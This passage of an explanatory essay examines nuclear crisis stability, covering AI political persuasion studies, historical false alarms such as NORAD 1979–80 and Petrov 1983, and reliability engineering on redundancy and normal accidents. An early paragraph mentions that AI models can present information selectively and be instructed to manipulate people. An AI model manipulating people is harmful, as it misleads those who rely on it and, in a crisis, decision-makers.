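A president in a nuclear crisis is unlikely to spend nine minutes debating an adversary's chatbot. The president has secure communications and a staff who can compare a claim with satellite images, radar and intercepted messages. Most participants in the experiments gave opinions on policy, which nobody could check this way. Velez and colleagues add that people who are highly engaged in politics tend to have the most stable attitudes, and national leaders and their advisers are among the most engaged.

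Warnings can also help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants that AI models could present information selectively and that people could instruct the models to manipulate. The warning gave some protection against political persuasion by AI. Intelligence officers are trained to expect deception, so they probably start out warier than the participants did. But they may be wary of the wrong things, and their training cannot remove the time pressure.

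The petition results may apply to decision-makers better than the opinion results do. An adviser who already favours a strike would only have to argue harder or act sooner, and AI seems to be good at getting people to act on views they already hold. But signing a petition, which takes a minute and risks almost nothing, is very different from recommending an act of war, and no experiment has tested serving leaders in a nuclear crisis.

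Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that digital influence could cause nuclear use. Hidden persuasion had little effect even under favourable conditions, Western governments rejected the dirty bomb story within hours, and there is no public evidence that fake recordings changed a decision in India or Pakistan. Trinkunas and Lin, who are pessimistic overall, acknowledge that battlefield use of new technologies has not yet contributed to nuclear escalation. They also point out that AI could help governments find real signals in a mass of data. Bronk thinks influence tools with simple uses and predictable effects are still a long way off, which should discourage an attacker who wants a specific result.

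A crisis can get worse without anyone concluding that an attack is likely. If a false report raises a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 3 to 6 per cent, the estimate is still far below the threshold for pre-emption, but the increase might be enough for the government to raise its nuclear alert level. Exposing the report as false after that might not calm the crisis, because the rival would be responding to real preparations.

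Secure channels also offer only limited protection, because encryption can show that a message came from the Russian defence minister but not that what he believes is true. If Shoigu was sincere in October 2022, the telephone calls accurately conveyed a mistaken belief. The unpredictability of influence operations is not entirely reassuring either, because an attacker who hopes only to cause confusion may not care what kind results.

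Scepticism also carries risks. As people learn how easily AI can fake a voice or a video, they may start to doubt genuine messages. If a leader trying to end a crisis published real footage of missiles returning to their bases, the rival's analysts might dismiss it as fake and so disregard their best evidence that no attack was coming.

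## Failures that nobody intended

Glitches are failures that no adversary caused and the designers did not foresee. Several times during the Cold War, glitches made warning screens in American and Soviet command centres show missiles that did not exist. In 2010, another glitch caused launch crews in Wyoming to lose contact with 50 missiles in their silos.

### What counts as a glitch

A worn-out part is not in itself a glitch, because engineers expect parts to wear out and keep spares. A known bug is not a glitch either, because the owner has already found it, even if it is not yet fixed. An operator's mistake is classed separately as a departure from procedure, and designers plan for many such mistakes. Sabotage is also excluded because an adversary causes it.

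Wear, bugs and mistakes can all trigger a glitch if the system responds in a way nobody planned for. For example, a burnt-out fuse that cuts power to a radar is an ordinary breakdown, but it triggers a glitch if the radar's computer then restarts and replays last week's exercise as live data.

In a component failure, a part stops doing its job, and a spare can fix the problem. In an interaction failure, every part does what it was built to do, and the trouble comes from how the parts work together or from conditions the designers did not consider. Fixing an interaction failure usually requires a change to the design. One such failure occurred in October 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The echoes were real, so a spare radar of the same design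 would have reported the same attack.

Most of the best-known cases combine the two.

### The wrong alarm at Volk Field, 1962

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and took it for an intruder. The guard shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which alerted other bases in the area. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* recounts that faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, one that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off.

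The political scientist Scott Sagan found the accounts of that night and published them in 1993. How the fighters were stopped is less well documented in later retellings. According to *Another "close call" story*, a post on a military forum, they were already heading for the runway when the base commander sent a truck to block their way. The error therefore probably lasted minutes, but the retellings give no exact time.

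The fighters carried nuclear weapons for use against Soviet bombers, so they could not have started a war by attacking the Soviet Union. The danger was that a weapon would explode over North America, perhaps after being fired at a friendly aircraft, in a week when many people would have taken the explosion for the first shot of a war. In *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, Sagan told Racket that each aircraft had a single pilot, whose determination and training were the only barrier to using the weapon.

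The guard and whoever wired the alarm both made ordinary mistakes. The wiring mistake could have gone unnoticed for years if the guard's mistake had not exposed it.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

The next two failures occurred at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian organisation that watches for attacks. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain how NORAD's warning network worked. Satellites looked for the heat of missile engines, and radars then looked for the missiles themselves. NORAD combined the data and sent its assessment to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC). All three also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so they could compare NORAD's assessment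 with what the sensors had detected.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from software that was simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. Early press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong tape, a version that Wright (2015) repeats in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* but that the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure, and a letter from March 1980 leaves open whether a person, a computer or both were to blame.

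The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not on board.

The declassified file *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), includes Secretary of Defense Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. In less than six minutes, they concluded the warning was false. Brown added that no nuclear-armed aircraft had gone into action and that nobody had raised the alert level of American nuclear forces.

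Other accounts disagree. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. According to a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "attack was underway". The official account, with its figure of six minutes, may be incomplete because Brown was reassuring a president about a system that his own department ran.

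Brown also told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat, but test data passed for real data again within four months of the original incident. On 5 March 1980, during tests at a new radar site, the system matched one simulated target to a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). No harm followed, because the site was not yet in operation.

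Before the false alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. Afterward, it got an entire test site separate from the live system. The site cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### A 46-cent chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where officers saw no sign of an attack, but the SAC controller still sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screens cleared and then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Later, submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screens.

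Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a declassified NORAD paper, notes that large numbers such as 200 and 2,000 suddenly appeared, and that they differed from one command centre to another.

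This started as a component failure, but two design choices turned it into a false warning of attack. The routine line-check message differed from a real warning by only a few digits, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other centres. Its officers could therefore truthfully report that they saw no sign of an attack while their own equipment was sending SAC warnings of incoming missiles.

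Hart and Goldwater found that all the command centres realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different centres were seeing different things. Ending the incident took roughly half an hour, by the times in Budura's paper. Partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, a telephone call that brings in more senior people. But under standard procedure, the call was also the signal for the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground, according to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), sent to the Pentagon.

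On 6 June, engineers looking for the fault ran the computers in the same configuration as before, and the false missile warnings returned. SAC's crews started their engines again. A smaller version of the failure had occurred on 28 May, which engineers had begun to analyse but had not solved. Even after they blamed the chip, they could not get it to fail again in tests. Brown reported this to Carter, who wrote an exclamation mark beside it.

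One of these alarms may have come close to reaching the president. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning by his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour better, and a fault that turned zeros into twos could produce 2,200. The same fault could not produce 250, so the story may have changed as it was retold.

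Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of its line checks and added a display of its outgoing messages. SAC had told its duty officer to send crews to their aircraft at any sign of attack. The officer would now usually compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

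Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new warning system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would not yet have come into view. He said he was far from certain, and 23 minutes passed before he knew that no attack was coming.

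Investigators concluded that sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like the heat of missile engines. The designers had chosen the satellites' orbits so that missiles would appear against the darkness of space, partly to avoid this kind of confusion. The precaution failed that night because of the positions of the Sun, the satellite and the clouds. This is the clearest interaction failure of the five historical cases, because the light was real and no part had broken.

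Most of what is known comes from the recollections of Petrov and his former commander, which became public in the 1990s. There is no Soviet equivalent of the American files on 1979 and 1980. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors could have waited for the radars, so it is unclear what they would have done if he had reported a real attack. But the month was tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and a wrong report from Petrov would have reached people who were already expecting the worst.

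### Fifty missiles out of contact, 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, about a ninth of America's land-based nuclear missiles. Their squadron had five underground control centres. Each centre had primary responsibility for ten missiles, but all five shared a network and took turns checking the status of all 50 missiles.

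The Air Force traced the trouble to a poorly seated circuit card in one centre's computer. According to press accounts at the time, that centre began sending signals out of turn, and more and more missiles responded with error codes. When quick fixes failed, the crews took all five centres off the network, which left the missiles without supervision. They restarted the centres one at a time and left the faulty one disconnected. The episode lasted less than an hour.

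The control centres were supposed to back each other up, but their shared network allowed a fault in one to disrupt the rest. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards. The Air Force said that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles. The fault did not affect submarines, bombers and about 400 other land-based missiles. The same failure would be far more serious for a country with only 50 missiles.

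### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

A civilian failure shows how far one fault can spread when many machines run the same software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to computers running Microsoft Windows. The update crashed an estimated 8.5 million of them, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some American emergency call centres lost service.

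CrowdStrike's investigation found a mismatch between two pieces of its software. The update used 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier updates had caused no trouble because they did not use the twenty-first. When the new file made the program look for it, the program read memory that it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software missed the problem because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

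The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not help computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again at every restart before they could receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. It took about ten days to get nearly all of them working.

The CrowdStrike outage is weak evidence of how likely a missile force is to fail in the same way. CrowdStrike could reach millions of computers at once because they were connected to the internet and accepted its updates automatically. A military network isolated from the internet does not receive updates this way, and its owners can test a new file on a few machines before installing it on the rest.

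However, isolation does not protect a network from a fault that its owners install. If they copy a flawed file to every control centre, the backups may fail together, and isolation could then slow the repair because nobody outside can send a correction. A single circuit card disrupted the network at F. E. Warren, which had no public internet connection. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore good evidence that identical software is dangerous, though it is a poor guide to how often nuclear networks suffer from it.

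### Three ways a glitch can erode stability

The failures of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were all false warnings. In the earlier formula, a false warning raises p, a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack. It can also affect the rival's estimate, because the rival may see the military response. If Soviet officers had watched American aircraft preparing to take off in June 1980, they would have seen no reason for it. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether this could start a chain reaction. An unnamed official did not rule it out, and hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

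The 1979 alarm, caused by a glitch, worried Soviet leaders. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and was particularly concerned by reports that America's top leaders had not known about it at the time. In a White House memo since published by the State Department, an adviser saw the complaint as part of a Soviet campaign that might affect NATO's upcoming decision on nuclear missiles in Europe. The United States replied that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

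A glitch can also take away a state's ability to communicate with its forces or retaliate, as one briefly did for part of the American force in 2010. In the formula, this raises S, the loss from being struck first. False warnings can have a similar effect if they teach officers to distrust their equipment. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June even after the officers knew the data were wrong. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if it had followed a stream of false data.

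The most direct danger is an unauthorised action. The Volk Field incident came closest, because the wrong alarm signalled armed aircraft to take off when no senior official had decided to send them. The formula does not cover such cases. It helps to require a lock or a second person, or to delay action until someone has checked.

### Near misses or working checks?

Officials mostly took the American false alarms as proof that the checks worked. Brown told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed" and had let people override the computers' mistakes. Hart and Goldwater, neither of whom ran the system, agreed that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. They thought it was prudent to send crews to their bombers, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack, and starting the engines was still many steps away from bombing anyone.

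These arguments are stronger than they may sound. False indications were routine, so officers had a lot of practice with them. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. An alarm in June 1978 took seven minutes to resolve. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning, because the radar that raised the alarm was one of the last in the warning sequence.

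Critics answer that the checks worked partly because of luck. Wright points out that superpower tension was fairly low in November 1979, and that the sensors might have detected an unrelated missile launch at the wrong moment. Such a coincidence was plausible, since one of the four threat assessment conferences followed a Soviet training launch of four missiles. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him. In 1985, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

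Some people inside the system were also uneasy. In October 1979, a report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon woke Odom. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". Hart and Goldwater later attributed the warning to a falling rocket body. But two days after the event, Odom had written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that this explanation was looking less likely and that there was no evidence of a malfunction. After the June 1980 alarms, he argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the military could not be left to investigate itself.

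One way to compare the cases is to ask what would have remained if the successful check had failed:

| Case | What stopped it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Volk Field, 1962 | Someone halted the aircraft before take-off | The judgement of each pilot |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Officers compared its warning with the sensors | A conference with the president, then the president's decision |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Petrov reported a false alarm | Ground radars, senior officers and political leaders |
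| F. E. Warren, 2010 | Crews restarted the control centres | The airborne command post and all other nuclear forces |

On this measure, Volk Field looks like the case with the greatest risk of unauthorised use of a weapon, although it is much less famous than the NORAD alarms. The NORAD cases look safer, provided that the remaining checks were independent of the one that worked. A president who has been told that 2,200 missiles are coming and has a few minutes to decide may not be a very independent check.

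The danger of a false warning also depends on the political situation. Suppose that a warning is 1,000 times as likely to appear during a real attack as at any other time. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 100,000 before the warning, it rises to only about 1 per cent. If it was already 5 per cent because of a severe crisis, it rises to 98 per cent, well above the pre-emption threshold of 80 per cent in the earlier example. If the other sensors then detect nothing, and such a result is 1,000 times less likely during a real attack than at any other time, the estimate falls back to 5 per cent. A glitch that is harmless in a calm year could therefore be very dangerous in a crisis, particularly if the same fault also affected the sensors that should have contradicted it.

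The absence of disaster in the known cases cannot settle the dispute, because most near misses would end well under either reading. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a serious false alarm has a 1 in 20 chance of causing nuclear use, which would be intolerable, or a 1 in 10,000 chance, which might be acceptable. After five such alarms without disaster, the probability that the 1 in 20 figure is correct falls only from 50 to 44 per cent.

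The record of false alarms is also subject to selection bias. If a false alarm had started a full nuclear war, there might be no archive and few historians to study it. People who can study the record will therefore tend to find that every alarm ended safely, even if the danger was high. This bias is weaker for smaller accidents, such as a single nuclear explosion over Wisconsin, which would have left many witnesses. The absence of such accidents is evidence that some of the checks work.

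The record is also incomplete. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980. Much less is known about false alarms in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea, whose leaders may have fewer sensors to compare and less time to decide. The critics are right that a safe ending proves little, but judging how close a near miss came to disaster requires knowing how often the remaining checks fail and whether a single fault could defeat them all.

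## Why failure becomes more likely as systems grow

The chance that every safeguard in a warning or command system fails together depends on how many parts the system has, how they affect each other and how well people can test them. Some of the formulas reliability engineers use for these factors support the common claim that systems become more likely to fail as they grow, though the claim doesn't hold for every system. Airliners, for example, have become much safer over the decades while also becoming far more complex.

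### More parts and more connections

Suppose that a system has n parts, that each has a chance q of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. The chance that every part survives the year is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The number of possible pairs of parts is n(n − 1)/2. If q is 1 in 10,000, both figures rise quickly:

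| Parts | Chance that at least one fails in a year | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 49,995,000 |

The chance that a system fails equals the chance that at least one part fails only if the system needs every part. Parts of a nuclear launch meet this condition. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines the US military's rules for testing its nuclear forces, Hayes (2026) gives the example of a missile with a 90 per cent chance of working and a crew with an 85 per cent chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it. Both must succeed, so the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent. The official estimate of the chance that a warhead will arrive leaves out the crew's chance of success.

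Any two parts of a system could produce an interaction failure, and a system with ten times as many parts has about a hundred times as many pairs. At ten pairs per working day, an engineer would need about two years to check every pair in a system of 100 parts and about 200 years for a system of 1,000. These figures are upper limits, since most pairs in a real system never affect each other, but they also leave out failures that involve three or more parts.

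Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are present from the start, and that it fails when an input from outside triggers one of them. The same formula still applies, with n as the number of inputs. A program that fails on one input in a billion and receives ten inputs a second will fail about once every three years.

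An ordinary input can cause software to fail. In 2007, eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites this software failure and concludes that error-free software is unrealistic outside extremely narrow uses.

The evidence on how a program's size affects its failure rate is weak. Larger programs generally contain more faults, but some faults cause errors far more often than others. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once in five years, far less often than a small program with one fault that appears every month.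 Proposed measures of software complexity have mostly turned out to measure size, and have been of little use for predicting dependability.

### What testing can show

If a system fails at a rate r, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with this confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 uses takes about 300 trials without a failure, and for once in 10,000 uses it takes about 30,000. The trials must also resemble real use, and the system must not change during them.

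Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. The standard for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years. The observer would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that it will run for another billion.

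Finding and fixing faults during testing makes a system more reliable, but the gains shrink as testing continues. In tests of one command and control system, total running time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The gains shrink because the faults that appear often are found first. The rest take longer to appear, and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

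The amount of testing needed also depends on how often a system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to show a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours. If the program had only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. This is mildly encouraging for launch equipment, which rarely has to act, but much less so for warning computers, which process data constantly. But a launch is hard to rehearse in a tenth of a second, because people have to receive the order, decode it and check that it is genuine.

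Engineers therefore need other evidence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends an explicit argument for a system's dependability that combines test results with other evidence about the system and its surroundings. Mathematical proof can be part of that argument, since it can cover every possible input. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof concerns a formal description of the system and its environment, and that description may leave something out. For example, even a correct proof of the radar software in Greenland would not have prevented the false alarm of 1960 if the description had omitted the Moon.

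### Backups and shared causes

Designers usually protect against the failure of a part by adding a backup. Suppose a command post has two radio links, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both links fail together only 1 time in a million.

If 5 per cent of each link's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, the two links fail together about 0.05 × 0.001 of the time, or 1 time in 20,000. That is about 50 times as often as they would without shared causes. A third link would help little if the same causes disabled it too. All three would still fail together close to 1 time in 20,000, compared with 1 in a billion without shared causes.

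Data from American nuclear power plants suggest that 5 per cent is a reasonable figure for some equipment. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), written for the US nuclear regulator, estimates that about 2 per cent of failures in a pair of redundant components were common-cause failures that disabled both, down from 4 per cent in older data. Each of these events is a failure of both components, so about 4 per cent of any one component's failures were shared. For the ten worst categories, which included water strainers, valves and pumps, the equivalent figures were about 7 to 27 per cent. Radios and computers may differ, but the study shows that shared causes matter even in an industry that works hard to prevent them.

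Identical copies of a program share all their faults, as the eight F-22s did. One solution is to have separate teams write different versions and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 1 in a million, this is about 3 in a trillion.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed together much more often than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places. Using several versions still made failure less likely than using one, but by much less than the formula predicted.

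Testing may not expose the problem either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed the versions fail independently, they would estimate one joint failure in roughly 10 billion hours, a thousandth of the true rate.

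In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan argues that adding guards as backup could make nuclear facilities less secure, for three reasons. An extra guard might be a thief or saboteur. Managers who feel safer may take more risks. Guards may also relax because they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder. Suppose that one careful guard misses 10 per cent of intruders. Two equally careful guards would together miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxed and missed 30 per cent, they would together miss 9 per cent, which is barely better than one careful guard. If each missed 40 per cent, they would together miss 16 per cent, which is worse.

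A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* adds other possible harms, such as guards no longer feeling valued. But Bunn notes that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan acknowledges. They do not show that extra guards, or extra officers checking a missile warning, bring no benefit.

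### How many sensors must agree

Adding sensors to a warning system affects missed attacks and false alarms differently. Suppose that each sensor has a 10 per cent chance of missing a real attack and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any given night. Real sensors should do much better, but these numbers make the pattern easy to see. If the sensors' errors are independent, the results depend on how many must agree before the system reports an attack:

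| Sensors that must agree | Chance of missing a real attack | Chance of a false alarm each night | Average frequency of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 11 times a year |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% | Once in 9 years |
| All 3 | 27% | 0.0001% | Once in 2,700 years |
| Any 2 of 10 | Almost zero | 0.43% | 3 times in 2 years |
| Any 4 of 10 | 0.001% | 0.0002% | Once in 1,400 years |

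With three sensors, a stricter rule reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The best choice depends partly on what the government plans to do with a warning. A state that would launch on warning has reason to fear both errors, while one whose forces can survive an attack can accept a stricter rule because it could still retaliate after a missed warning.

Adding sensors can make a warning system safer, provided its owners also change how many must agree before they act. If a government expands from three sensors to ten but still acts when any two agree, false alarms become about 14 times as common. If it requires four of the ten to agree, it gets fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than it did with two of three.

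These benefits depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. If 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that triggers all three, the rule that all three must agree produces a false alarm about once in five years instead of once in 2,700 years. Three satellites of the same design might all register the same sunlight as missiles, so a radar would be a better check than another satellite. A majority vote also cannot correct an error introduced after the vote, such as the one a faulty chip put into NORAD's outgoing messages in 1980.

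### Normal accidents and nuclear weapons

These formulas work best when engineers know how the parts can affect each other. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more concerned with systems where engineers don't know this. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that some systems will eventually fail catastrophically because of how they are designed, and he called such failures "normal" for that reason, even if they are rare.

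Perrow's theory concerns systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways operators cannot understand at the time. In tight coupling, one event triggers the next so fast that people have little time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when two departments book the same room, someone has time to find another. A nuclear reactor has both properties, so its operators may have to keep a failure from getting worse before they understand it.

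Three Mile Island illustrates the theory. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and the core partly melted.

It is hard to make a system both less complex and less tightly coupled. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this as an organisational dilemma. Decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralising it does the opposite. Governments face a version of this dilemma when they decide whether to delegate launch authority.

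Sagan applied Perrow's theory to the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), where he also described the Volk Field incident. He thought the near misses of the Cuban Missile Crisis and other episodes were evidence against the more optimistic view that well-run organisations can prevent such accidents. In his account, an individual's good sense, circumstances outside the organisation's control or luck often prevented disaster.

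In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan concludes that the military controlled its nuclear weapons less successfully than people had thought, but more successfully than they should have expected. He saw the problems as evidence of "the inherent limits of organizational safety", not of incompetence. If he is right, replacing careless officers with careful ones would help only up to a point.

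### The high-reliability reply

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and several nuclear power plants among their cases. The researchers found that these organisations put safety first, train constantly, keep backups and encourage people to report mistakes. They also let people close to a problem act on it. On a carrier, for example, a junior sailor who sees something on the deck can stop an aircraft from landing.

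Aircraft carriers challenge Perrow's theory because their flight decks are both complex and tightly coupled. Aircraft land within seconds of each other on a crowded, moving ship that also carries fuel and bombs. If organisation and training can make that fairly safe, complexity and tight coupling alone do not determine how often disasters happen.

The two views are more compatible than they may seem. A carrier that operates safely for 20 years is consistent with both, because Perrow did not claim that normal accidents are frequent and the high-reliability researchers did not claim that good organisations never have accidents. Neither theory quantifies how far good management can reduce the accident rate, which is the practical question.

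It is also hard to decide which accidents count as evidence for Perrow's theory. He attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Chernobyl disaster to serious management failures, and did not regard them as normal accidents. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because investigators can find a management failure behind almost any disaster.

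Even Three Mile Island has another possible explanation, which *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) presents as a complement to Perrow's. According to the paper, staff handled minor faults with improvised fixes for years. These fixes gradually became standard practice, until the written procedures no longer matched how people ran the plant. If this explanation is right, better management might have prevented the accident, or at least made it easier for the operators to recognise what was happening.

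Aircraft carriers also have an advantage over nuclear forces because their crews launch and land real aircraft all the time and quickly learn which practices fail. Missile crews rehearse often, but nobody has ever fought a nuclear war against another nuclear-armed state, and a rehearsal can reveal only the problems that its designers thought to include or happened to provoke.

### How larger systems become safer

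Growth does not have to raise the risk of failure as much as it does in the first formula, because added parts can serve as backups. A system with 10,000 essential parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. Giving every part a backup doubles the number of parts, but the system then fails only if both members of a pair fail. If failures are independent, the system's annual chance of failure drops to about 0.01 per cent. Shared causes remove much of this benefit, but even if 5 per cent of failures disable both members of a pair, the chance is 4.9 per cent, still far lower than in the original system.

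Modular design reduces the number of interactions. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of parts. If engineers divide it into ten modules of 100 parts and allow the modules to communicate only through defined connections, there are 49,500 possible pairs within the modules and 45 pairs of modules. This works only if the modules are separate, because parts that share a power supply or a cooling system can affect each other even if the design shows no link between them.

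Computers can also detect and correct errors before they spread. For example, a sender can attach a number calculated from the contents of a message, and the receiver can repeat the calculation and reject the message if the numbers differ. This check would probably catch the error if a chip changed zeros to twos after the sender had calculated the number, but it would not catch a false missile report that was already in the message by then.

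Learning can make even common-cause failures less frequent. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number recorded at American nuclear power plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Cases in which a whole group of redundant components failed fell from 5 a year to one every two years. Too few plants closed during this time to explain a tenfold drop. But as these failures become rarer, engineers have less data for estimating how likely the next one is.

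Modern airliners contain far more software than those of the 1960s, yet they have far fewer fatal accidents per flight. Airlines fly tens of millions of flights a year, investigators study the crashes and publish their findings, and manufacturers then change the whole fleet. But some of these changes came only after many people had died. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software.

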